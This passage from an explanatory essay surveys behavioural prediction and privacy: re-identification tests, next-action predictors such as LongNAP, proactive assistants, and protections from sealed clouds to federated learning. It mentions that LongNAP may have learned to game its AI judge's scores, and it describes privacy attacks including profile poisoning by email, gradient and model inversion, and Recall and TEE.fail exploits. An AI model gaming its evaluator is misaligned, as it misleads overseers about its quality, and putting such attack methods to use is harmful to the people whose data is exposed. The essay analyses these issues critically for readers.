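Changing pseudonyms regularly gives only limited protection. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) describes a neural network that uses electricity consumption to match households from one week to the next, even though their pseudonyms change every week. The test covered up to 67,309 households, and for most of them the network had only one earlier week of data. Its accuracy fell as the number of households grew, but frequent pseudonym changes, which had stopped earlier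 attacks, did not stop this one. *Expanding the attack surface* likewise found that accuracy fell only slowly with population size for location and grocery shopping records.

Breaking up the record worked much better in one large test. The European Union requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competitors. Under the European Commission's rules of July 2026, Alphabet must cut each user's history into fragments of at most three related searches, give only the day and a broad region, and remove searches that contain rare terms. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find 98,501 real people in a sample of this data. They built profiles from public sources, such as conference programmes, and Google checked the suspected matches. They found about 93 of the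 people they were looking for, or 0.094%.

Under an earlier, looser draft of the rules, testers working for Alphabet had identified several people in less than two hours, so the details of the rules matter. The final rules combine several measures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the protection comes from the fragments. The test also provides little evidence about people who don't appear in conference programmes or sports results, and it did not measure what a competitor could infer about someone without naming them.

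d'Entremont and colleagues consider the remaining risk of identification insignificant, given the security and contractual limits on whoever receives the data. But each confirmed match took only about three hours and cost €105, which they say would not deter an attacker. An intruder who wants one particular person would probably fail, while one who is happy to find anybody could afford to keep looking.

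The rules also protect only the person who searches. A term counts as rare unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for it within 13 months. If enough people look up a local teacher, the teacher's name can stay in the data, along with any illness someone typed after it.

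## Predicting a person's next action

Next action prediction means forecasting what a particular person will do next from their past and current behaviour. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) define the task formally for phones and computers in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They represent a person's activity as a sequence of events, each consisting of an action and sometimes a picture of the screen. At any moment, the software has to forecast the next h events from the last k. For example, after someone has snoozed an alarm three times, it might forecast that they will snooze it again, then dismiss it and open the phone.

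### A household with three states

The simplest useful predictor is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so k is 1. Suppose that sensors in a one-person household record every hour whether the resident is out, awake at home or asleep. The software counts how often each state followed each of the others and turns the counts into probabilities:

| Now | Out in an hour | Awake at home in an hour | Asleep in an hour |
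|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Awake at home | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Asleep | 0% | 10% | 90% |

To predict whether a resident will be out in two hours, the software adds the probabilities of each sequence of events that ends with them out. A resident who is awake at home now could go out in the first hour and stay out (0.1 × 0.9) or stay in for an hour and then go out (0.8 × 0.1). The total probability is 17%.

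In the long run, this resident spends a third of the time in each state. The best forecast for the next hour is always "no change", which is right 87% of the time on average. But this forecast never predicts that the resident will go out, which is what a burglar would want to know.

The chain also ignores the time of day, so it gives the resident the same chance of going to bed at noon as at midnight. A longer memory would help, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Three states over 16 hours allow 3^16 sequences, or about 43 million, most of which would never appear in the resident's records. Newer systems use language models partly because they can treat similar histories alike.

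### A ceiling on accuracy

In 2010, Song and colleagues asked how accurately the best possible method could predict where people will be. They used three months of phone records from 50,000 people, according to *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018). Such records show which mast handled a call or message, so they track a person's movements only roughly.

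Song and colleagues estimated the entropy of each person's movements, which is the average uncertainty about the next location once the earlier ones are known. An entropy of zero means that the next location is certain, and an entropy of one bit is equivalent to a coin toss. A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If S is the entropy, N the number of places the person visits and Π the highest possible share of correct predictions, then

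S = −Π log2(Π) − (1 − Π) log2(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log2(N − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether a prediction is right. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other places is correct when the prediction is wrong.

For the resident in the example, the entropy is 0.47 bits when they are out or asleep and 0.92 bits when they are awake at home, with an average of 0.62 bits. With three states, the formula gives an upper limit on prediction accuracy of about 89%. The best method achieves 87%, just below this limit.

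Song and colleagues found a ceiling of 93% for the phone users, with little variation between people, and a lower limit of 70%. This was true even of people who travelled widely. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, shows the ceiling levelling off at about 93% for people who typically range more than 10 kilometres.

### Why 93% is misleading

*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that most of that predictability comes from people staying where they are. The ceiling also depends on how frequent and precise the location readings are. The resident in the example changes state about 3.2 times a day, so predicting "no change" is right 87% of the time with hourly readings. With readings every six minutes, it would be right nearly 99% of the time, although the resident would be no more predictable. When the 2016 paper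 measures the predictability of actual movement, the ceiling falls to about 71%.

The entropy itself is also uncertain, because researchers have to estimate it from a limited record. Song and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv algorithms, which compress a sequence by exploiting its repetitions. The record of a regular life compresses well, so its compressed length indicates its entropy. But this estimate approaches the true value very slowly as the record grows, according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018). For short records or people who visit many places, the estimate is usually too high, which makes the calculated ceiling on predictability too low.

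A method can then beat its supposed ceiling. Lu and colleagues put the ceiling at 88% for another group of phone users, but simple Markov chains exceeded it for some of them. The theory assumes stable habits, and the researchers suggested that these users' habits had changed during the recording.

*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reports that Smith and colleagues lowered the upper limit on prediction accuracy to 81% to 85% by counting only the places a person could reach in time. With fewer possible places, each wrong prediction accounts for less uncertainty, so the same entropy implies more wrong predictions.

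Some of these corrections raise the ceiling and others lower it, so no single figure can replace 93%. For privacy, the 71% figure for actual movement is probably more informative, because a new destination usually reveals more about a person than another hour in the same place.

### How LongNAP predicts phone use

Someone using a phone can do thousands of different things next, so a table of probabilities is no longer practical. Shaikh and colleagues built LongNAP (Long-context Next Action Predictor) for this problem. Their data came from Screenomics, an existing research collection of screenshots from 257 adults' phones. They chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in spring 2021, which gave them 1.9 million screenshots and 1,837 hours of use.

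A vision-language model, which can process pictures as well as text, turned these screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds. LongNAP receives the last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, so its predictions cover only about the next two minutes of screen time.

Suppose a researcher has just opened an email with critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a line of reasoning, for instance that the researcher may revise the paper. It uses this line to search its memory, which contains notes from earlier predictions and the events that led to them. The search favours notes with matching words and recent dates, and a note's weight falls by about 40% a day. It might find notes recording that the researcher puts off writing, prefers the chat program Slack and delegates work to colleagues. LongNAP then revises its reasoning and predicts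 that the researcher will check the experiment results, open Slack and message the coauthors.

Nobody has to label the right answers for training, because the researchers can wait and see what the person did. LongNAP makes several attempts at each prediction. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares each attempt with the eight actions that followed and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. Training makes LongNAP more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that earned high scores, including its choices of what to search for. LongNAP also adds the note from the best attempt to its memory.

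Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy for each person on the first two weeks of data. They used the third week to choose the best version and the fourth to test it:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small open model (Qwen-2.5-VL-7B) without training | 0.18 |
| The same model with examples from the person's past | 0.20 |
| The same model with conventional training | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.26 |
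| Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| LongNAP, built on the small open model | 0.38 |

Shaikh and colleagues counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5, and 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions did. To measure LongNAP's confidence, they had it make 20 predictions for the same moment and checked how similar the predictions were. When the predictions agreed most closely, about 26% were well aligned.

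Some people were much more predictable than others. LongNAP scored 0.46 for one participant, who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. But Gemini scored 0.42 for the same person without special training, so the routine probably explains most of LongNAP's score. The lowest score for any participant was 0.30.

The gains were smaller for new users. Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others. It averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini, and did no better than Gemini for two of the five. Models trained on each of these five people's own data averaged 0.38. So a company would predict a stranger's behaviour much less well than that of a customer it had observed for two weeks, at least with a training group this small.

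### What the score measures

Gemini scores each prediction by how similar the whole predicted sequence is to the real one, so a score of 0.38 does not mean that LongNAP got 38% of the actions right. In one example that scored 0.6, both sequences involved opening a dashboard and examining the results of an experiment, but the clicks differed and only the real sequence ended in another program. A prediction of watching music videos, when the person was analysing experiments, scored 0.

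The score also depends on machine-written descriptions of what people did. In a separate test on computer recordings, captions made from screenshots alone scored 0.60 for similarity to human descriptions, and adding keyboard and mouse data raised this to 0.70. The phone data included no such input. LongNAP may therefore have lost points for correct predictions when the captions were wrong, or gained points by learning how the caption model describes things.

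Gemini scored LongNAP both during training and in the final test, so LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that Gemini scored highly, an advantage the other methods did not have. To check this, two of the researchers compared predictions themselves, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. LongNAP was therefore probably better than the alternatives, but this result is weaker evidence of how good it was in absolute terms.

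The score does not measure whether an action mattered, whether the person was glad to have done it or whether help would have been welcome. A correct prediction that someone will keep scrolling counts as much as one that they will ring a clinic. The score also does not show how well a company could answer a narrower question, such as whether someone is about to buy something, which could be much easier than predicting eight actions in a row.

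### Notes that outlast the screenshots

LongNAP creates a new privacy risk because it writes down and keeps its conclusions about a person's habits and preferences in plain language, which an employer or a thief could search and understand in minutes. A conventional predictor stores habits as numbers that are hard for anyone to read. The written notes also improve LongNAP's predictions. Without written reasoning, the average score for five of the participants fell from 0.38 to 0.30.

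LongNAP cleared its memory after each pass through the training data. Shaikh and colleagues also released powerNAP, a version that learns continuously while someone uses a computer. It discards the recorded actions after training on them once, but it never resets its memory. Deleting the raw data limits what a thief could steal, but it also removes much of the evidence someone would need to challenge a note in the model's memory.

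The notes can also be wrong, because LongNAP keeps the reasoning that led to the best prediction, and false reasoning can lead to a correct prediction. For example, LongNAP might note that someone avoids a colleague's messages out of dislike, when the two have agreed to talk by phone. The messages would go unopened in either case. Shaikh and colleagues leave the question of whether the reasoning is accurate to future work.

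Older notes become less likely to appear in a search, and a new note can replace one that is nearly identical, but neither mechanism sets an expiry date. The trained model may also retain traces of the person's habits. Because screenshots show both sides of a conversation, the notes can describe friends and colleagues who never installed the software.

### General User Models

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system whose main output is statements about a person, such as "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding". The system, called a General User Model, produces these statements from screenshots, emails or notifications. It gives each one a confidence score, the evidence for it and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system searches for related statements and rewrites them.

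In a test of the system, 18 people each gave it 200 of their own emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Simpler versions without the search and revision steps were almost as accurate, but a version without search gave much worse confidence estimates. Some accurate statements were fairly trivial, such as one saying that a person found a website's notifications annoying.

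Five other people then let the system monitor their computer screens for five days. Its conclusions were right 79% of the time, and some were uncomfortable. It inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix errors in a research project, and both confirmed this. One participant said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. Two sometimes forgot it was running.

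The system has a privacy filter based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. Before saving an observation, it identifies the type of information, whom it concerns and who would receive it. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another found that the system had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence. A stranger can therefore change someone's profile by sending them a message, and an attacker could do so deliberately.

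In the screen study, the filter saved inferences about sensitive topics because the participant had discussed those topics with other people. Under Nissenbaum's theory, this is a mistake, because telling a friend something does not mean agreeing that software may record it.

Users can edit or delete any statement, which is an advantage over a hidden advertising profile. But when the system classifies a statement as false, it reduces the confidence to zero and keeps the statement in the file "for transparency", although ordinary searches no longer return it. Shaikh and colleagues recommend running everything on the user's own device, which would limit who can read that file.

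### Actions and intentions

An action is something a device can record, such as booking a flight, while an intention is what the person is trying to achieve. Several intentions can lead to the same action. LongNAP can check a predicted action by waiting a few minutes, but waiting can't show for certain why the person did it. People also have intentions they never act on.

In *Small Models, Big Results*, Google researchers Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to run on a phone to infer people's intentions from what they do on screen. One model first summarises each step from the screenshot, the user's action and the steps just before and after it. Another model then combines the summaries into one sentence about what the user wanted.

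The first model tended to speculate about the user's motives, which could mislead the second model. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the first model a separate field for speculation and deleted its contents before the next stage. They also trained the second model only on details that appeared in the summaries, because otherwise it learned to invent details that the summaries left out.

The score measures the overlap between the real and inferred intentions after each is broken into individual facts, such as the destination and date of a flight. On website tasks, the small model scored 0.75 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.73. On phone tasks, both scored 0.63. Inferring intentions therefore doesn't require a data centre, which makes it cheap to do for everyone who owns a phone.

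But the test was easier than real life. The people in the recordings were carrying out assigned tasks, so there was a written intention to compare with. Most tasks took only five to seven steps, and the web tasks stayed on a single site. Real users change their minds and switch between apps, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

Some intentions also leave no trace. One person had the task of deleting all emails from a certain sender, but there weren't any, so the recording showed only a search. Even when the task succeeds, it can remain unclear why someone made a choice, such as whether they picked a flight for its price or its departure time. In an earlier study, people who described the intention behind the same recording agreed in only 80% of cases on the web and 76% on phones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these rates may be a practical upper limit for software, too.

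The assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) also stores the intentions it infers. It watches what someone does on a computer and collects detailed rules about when to help. A final step condenses these rules into a short model of the user's "underlying intentions and assistance preferences". The instructions for this step sensibly warn against treating a recurring app or task as a preference. They also call for inferences drawn from several observations instead of paraphrases, so the finished profile goes beyond what the person did or said.

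### Assistants that act before the user asks

Several companies brought such assistants to ordinary customers in 2026. OpenAI launched "dots" in September, and Meta's rival, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its release, according to Siegler (2026) in *Profoundly Proactive*. In June, Kashif (2026) reported in *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone* that Google wants Gemini Intelligence to handle tasks across Android apps on its own. The same month, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Apple's upgraded Siri needs deep access to personal data that the company had walled off for years.

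Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It can monitor a user's work and suggest the next steps or complete them. At first, dots were available only on the more expensive plans, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager.

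In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot may detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. This relies on a guess about what the user wants, which is very safe in this case because few people would object to getting $300 back.

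However, the dot requests approval for the refund only after it has found the purchase, tracked the price and predicted that the user would want the money. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Users also choose which apps to connect, and that choice probably protects their privacy more than the later approvals, because it determines what the dot can observe.

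Shaikh and colleagues' demonstration assistant, SleepWalk, shows how acting on predictions can go wrong even when they are accurate. It passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that can operate the computer. If someone habitually procrastinates, the most accurate prediction may be that they will procrastinate again, and an assistant that carried it out would work against what they intend. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this problem but have not solved it.

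### Why alerts about rare intentions are mostly wrong

When an intention is rare, most of a system's alerts can be wrong, as with tests for rare illnesses such as emphysema. Suppose a system tries to detect which employees intend to resign within a month, and 1% of them do. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of those who intend to leave, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly ignores 95% of the rest. Among 10,000 employees, it flags 90 of the 100 who intend to leave and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of its alerts are right.

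The result depends heavily on how common the intention is:

| Share who have the intention | Correct alerts per 10,000 people | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The system's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three rows. For even half of the alerts to be correct at a 1% base rate, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. The assumed values are also generous, since people agree only about four times in five on this task.

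Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the system checked everyone monthly and its errors were independent, within a year it would flag 46% of the employees who never intended to leave (1 − 0.95^12). In practice, it would probably misjudge the same people repeatedly, so it would wrongly flag fewer employees in total.

An alert that is right 15% of the time can still be useful if a mistake costs little. The assistant built on General User Models weighs this explicitly. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is useful, B its benefit, F the cost of a needless interruption and M the cost of missing a chance to help. The assistant interrupts if

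pB − (1 − p)F > −pM, or p > F ÷ (B + M + F).

If F and M are both 1 and B is 8, any suggestion with more than a 10% chance of being useful is worth showing, so 15% is enough. If F, the harm from a false alarm, is 100 instead, the chance has to exceed 92%. The lower threshold suits tips about suit hire, and the higher one may well suit suspicions of disloyalty at work. The formula works fairly well for a personal assistant because the same person gets the benefits and suffers the harm. An employer using it could leave harm to the employee out of F.

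An employer would also struggle to find out how often its alerts were wrong. If the system flags an employee as likely to leave, and the employee stays after being offered a pay rise, the alert may have been false or the pay rise may have worked.

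## How far local processing, federated learning and added noise protect

To predict what someone will do next, a system must process records of what they did before, and its designer chooses where that happens. The software can run entirely on the person's own device, or the device can do the first part of the calculation and leave the rest to an edge server. The device can also send everything to a shared edge server or to a sealed cloud, a data centre built so that even its operator can't read customers' requests.

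| Arrangement | What leaves the device | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything local | Nothing, unless the app uploads its results | The owner, other software on the device and anyone who can unlock it |
| Split model | Half-finished calculations | The edge server's operator, after reconstructing the input |
| Shared edge server | The recording or request itself | The edge server's operator |
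| Sealed cloud | An encrypted request | The approved software, while it works on the answer |

Local processing has become more practical, as Cohen and colleagues showed with models small enough to run on a phone. Shaikh and colleagues expect much of next action prediction to run on computers that the user owns or manages.

"Processed on your device" describes where the calculation happens, and a company can still upload the result, as with the fingerprints from a smart television. A phone could likewise store a year of step counts locally and upload only the inference that its owner probably has diabetes, which an insurer would much rather have than the step counts.

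### Microsoft Recall

Data stored only on the device is still a target for attackers. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a way for people to search everything they had seen on their Windows PC. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text and stores both on the computer.

In the first design of Microsoft's Recall, any program running under the user's account could read the Recall database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah wrote a tool, TotalRecall, that made copying it "trivially simple", in the words of an Ars Technica article reposted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall' Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. Critics called Recall a "privacy nightmare", and Microsoft delayed the launch by almost a year, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Recall Criticised Again As New Tool Exposes Potential Data Risks*.

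Microsoft used the time to redesign Recall. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*, Recall is now off by default, encrypts what it stores, filters out sensitive content such as financial details, and opens only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. It decrypts the data in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read.

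Tests in 2025 found gaps in Recall's filter and sign-in. The Register reported in August that Recall still saved some card numbers and passwords. In April, the researcher Kevin Beaumont had found that a PIN was enough to open the store once the owner had set it up with a face or fingerprint, and a partner often knows the PIN.

In April 2026, Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, which waits until the user signs in and then takes the data from AIXHost.exe, the program that displays the timeline, after the enclave has decrypted it. The tool doesn't attack the encryption itself, which Hagenah called "rock solid". The attack needs no administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

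Microsoft replied that this is how Recall is documented to work, and that time limits and restrictions on repeated queries reduce the damage. Microsoft has a point, since malware running as the user can read most of what the user can read anyway. However, Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* notes that Microsoft had earlier said its design would stop malware from exploiting the user's own access. Recall also lets an intruder see what was on the screen in the weeks before the break-in, rather than only from that day onward.

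A court may also want to see what a user did in the past. Microsoft can't hand over records it doesn't hold, but police can seize a computer, and a judge may order its owner to produce what is on it. Many of these records would not have existed before Recall. Recall also affects people who write to its users, because a message they set to disappear can survive as a screenshot on the recipient's PC. For this reason, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default in May 2025.

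### What half-finished calculations reveal

A device too weak to run a whole model can split it with an edge server. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting list, called the intermediate output, to the server, which runs the rest. This seems like a good compromise because the device doesn't send the original photograph or sentence.

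When a device runs a model's first layers and sends the output to a server, that output has to contain most of what matters about the input, because the later layers have nothing else to work with. An operator who knows the first layers can search for an input that would produce the same output. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) used this method to recover recognisable images. The images got worse when the device ran more layers, but the model is split so that the device can run fewer.

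Intermediate outputs expose text even more. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that, for standard language models, two different texts practically never produce the same intermediate output. Their method recovers the text one word at a time by trying each word in the model's vocabulary and keeping the one that reproduces the observed output. It needs the model's weights and accurate intermediate outputs, both of which the operator of a split model normally has. Adding noise to the outputs makes the search harder, but also makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

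The operator of a shared edge server does not need to make even this effort, because the server receives the recording itself. Privacy then depends on who runs the server and what they keep, and a driver is unlikely to know either about a roadside unit.

### How a sealed cloud proves what it runs

Most people can't run the largest models at home, and these models can only process requests in readable form. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute on 10 June 2024 to address this problem. A phone is meant to send data only to servers that can prove which software they are running.

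According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company calculates a measurement of every piece of software that will run on the servers. A measurement is a short code that changes if even one character of the program changes. Apple publishes the measurements in a log from which it can't remove entries without detection. When a server starts up, a security chip lets only approved code run, measures that code and signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the measurements to the server's encryption key.

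The phone then checks the attestation. If the measurements match an entry in the public log, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server and a few others can read it. The machines that route requests within the data centre don't have the key. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the phone's internet address. The phone uses single-use tokens that confirm its right to use the service but don't identify its owner.

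The server is supposed to delete the request as soon as it answers. It has no general logging system, engineers cannot log in to it remotely, and it discards its storage keys at every restart. To read one person's requests, an attacker would have to break into many servers, because nobody can direct that person's traffic to a particular machine.

An attestation proves which software is running, but somebody still has to check that the software is harmless. Apple publishes the finished programs within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. It also publishes part of the source code, but Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match. The proof also relies on the company that makes the chip. The security firm Trail of Bits noted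 in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

Google's version, Private AI Compute, requires more trust. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review it, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The phone encrypts its request with a key it already has. A Google key store uses the matching secret key only for a server approved by Borg Prime, Google's central control system, which checks the attestation. Google published the measurements of its programs in a ledger, but in November 2025 it was only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

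Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole. They consider this unavoidable, because a company that builds the chips can always build in a way to copy the data. In theory, homomorphic encryption would solve this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. But so far it can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

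### What outsiders found in the sealed clouds

Dittmar and colleagues examined the Apple software on phones and Macs and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also found that users can't restrict the device to local models, and that it doesn't show when it uses the cloud. Proofreading and image generation ran on the Mac, while summarising a note, making a list and suggesting a reply to an email used Apple's servers. They write that enabling the system sends all of a user's emails to the cloud, but this seems too strong, because they also list the Mail app's automatic previews as running locally.

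The tokens differed from Apple's description in several ways. The supposedly single-use tokens worked between two and five times. Each one also contains a value that can link it to the longer-lived token it came from, and so link a person's requests together. Only the server handling the request receives everything needed to make that link, which limits the risk.

Dittmar and colleagues also repeated questions between December 2025 and March 2026 and found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. This matches Apple's promise, but it is rather weak evidence that the servers delete requests, because a server could keep a copy without using it in an answer.

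Anonymity made a different attack possible. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, copied the tokens from one Mac to another and used them to access Apple's service. Apple had not tied the tokens to a device, so its servers couldn't distinguish the thief from the owner. The attacker gets free computing and uses up the victim's daily allowance, but does not see the victim's requests. Apple paid a bounty and issued a fix in macOS 26.2.

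A more serious flaw concerned the attestation. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a researcher at Sentry Security found that a doctored software package could write extra files to a server as the server started up. One such file made the server send its activity records to an outside address. These records left out the text of requests but included each request's length and the app it came from, the kind of metadata that revealed so much in home network traffic. The attestation covered the programs but not these files, so a tampered server looked the same as a clean one.

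The researcher tested this only in the simulator Apple provides for such work, and no one has reported an attack on the real service. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery and fixed the flaw. The fault was in Apple's code, but an outsider would probably never have found it if Apple had not published the software.

WhatsApp also has a sealed cloud, which summarises messages and suggests wording. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems from a 12-week review, eight of them of high severity. In one, the system accepted attestations without checking that they were recent. In another, someone controlling the host machine could change the behaviour of approved software through its settings. A separate NCC Group review found 21 more problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that, before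 launch, Meta patched the flaws that compromised privacy. It concludes that anything the attestation doesn't measure can become a vulnerability, as the Apple flaw illustrates.

### Attacks with a soldering iron

All these designs rely on nobody tampering with the hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with *TEE.fail*, an attack they first disclosed in October 2025. They used second-hand parts to build, for less than $1,000, a device that records the data passing between a server's processor and its memory.

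The data on that connection are encrypted, but on the Intel and AMD servers that Chuang and colleagues tested, the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted pattern. By matching patterns, they extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestations. With that key they could sign false attestations, so a completely unprotected machine could pass as a sealed one. They also passed NVIDIA's check for graphics processors by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Intel and AMD say their products don't promise to stop physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

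The attacker needs physical access to the server, so this mostly threatens customers who don't trust the data centre's operators. Google's system uses AMD's protection for some of its servers, and the NCC Group review did not cover that platform.

Apple now depends partly on the same kind of hardware. In June 2026 it announced that its most demanding requests would run on Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra precautions. A public ledger records every machine in the fleet, and for components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forged Intel statement alone should not be enough to make a machine trusted. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so early users of the preview did not have all of them.

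### Federated learning and what an update contains

The sealed cloud protects a request while a trained model answers it. Training a model is a separate problem, because the company wants to learn from many people's behaviour. Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the raw data. The server sends the current model to thousands of phones. Each phone adjusts the model to fit its own records and sends back only the adjustments, called an update. The server then averages the updates into a new model. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has used this method since 2017 to learn which word people are likely to type next.

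An update is not the data, but it is a calculation from the data, and sometimes it is easy to reverse. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds a number b, so that its output is z = w·x + b. Training measures the error L and calculates how L would change with each weight, which is the gradient:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z.

Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for b gives x. Suppose x is (1, 0, 1), meaning that a resident was at home at 8:00 and 20:00 but not at 12:00, and ∂L/∂z is 0.2. The phone sends (0.2, 0, 0.2) for the weights and 0.2 for b. The server divides and recovers (1, 0, 1), so it learns when the resident was at home.

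Mixing several examples makes this harder. If the phone adds a second day, (1, 1, 0), for which ∂L/∂z is −0.1, the totals are (0.1, −0.1, 0.2) and 0.1. The same division gives (1, −1, 2), which matches neither day. But a real network has many neurons, and an attacker can combine the information from each.

Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could do this for whole networks. Their method, the first well-known example of gradient inversion, starts with a random image and a random label and calculates the gradient that they would produce. It then adjusts both until the gradient matches the one that the victim sent. In formal terms, it looks for the input x′ and label y′ that minimise

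‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²,

where g is the victim's gradient. They recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, from batches of up to eight, and much of the wording of short texts.

Those tests were run under conditions that favoured the attacker. In a real system, a phone usually trains on many examples over several steps, changing the model at each step, before it sends an update. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested the leading attacks under such conditions and judged them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Even simple processing of the updates before they were sent often stopped an attack.

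Text is again the exception. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of large language models. Words come from a fixed list, so an attacker can test whether each one could have contributed to the gradient instead of searching through every possible input. The method fails when a batch contains too many words for the size of the model. This result is probably the more relevant one for behavioural data, because a log of separate events, such as a door opening and a lamp going on, is more like text than like a photograph.

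### What secure aggregation prevents

The server needs only the average of the updates, not any individual update. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues at Google developed secure aggregation, which hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

Suppose that three homes have updates of 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of homes agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts:

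| Home | Update | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | +70 | +20 | 93 |
| B | 5 | −70 | – | +40 | −25 |
| C | 4 | −20 | −40 | – | −56 |

The server adds 93, −25 and −56 to get the correct total, 12, but the individual messages look random. The real protocol uses very large numbers and can still work if phones drop out halfway.

Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of participants' updates, stops a server that follows the protocol from reconstructing one person's data from their update. It works less well against a dishonest server. If homes A, B and C take part and the server secretly controls B and C, it can subtract their updates from the total to get A's. In 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described a subtler attack, in which the server sends everyone except the victim a model designed to produce an update of zero,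 so the total equals the victim's update. Devices can defend against this attack by checking that they all received the same model.

Even a correctly computed total can reveal information about an individual. If only one person in the group typed a certain name, the finished model may have learned it from them. Preventing this requires adding noise.

### Differential privacy and a survey of 10,000 homes

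Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a system releases. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

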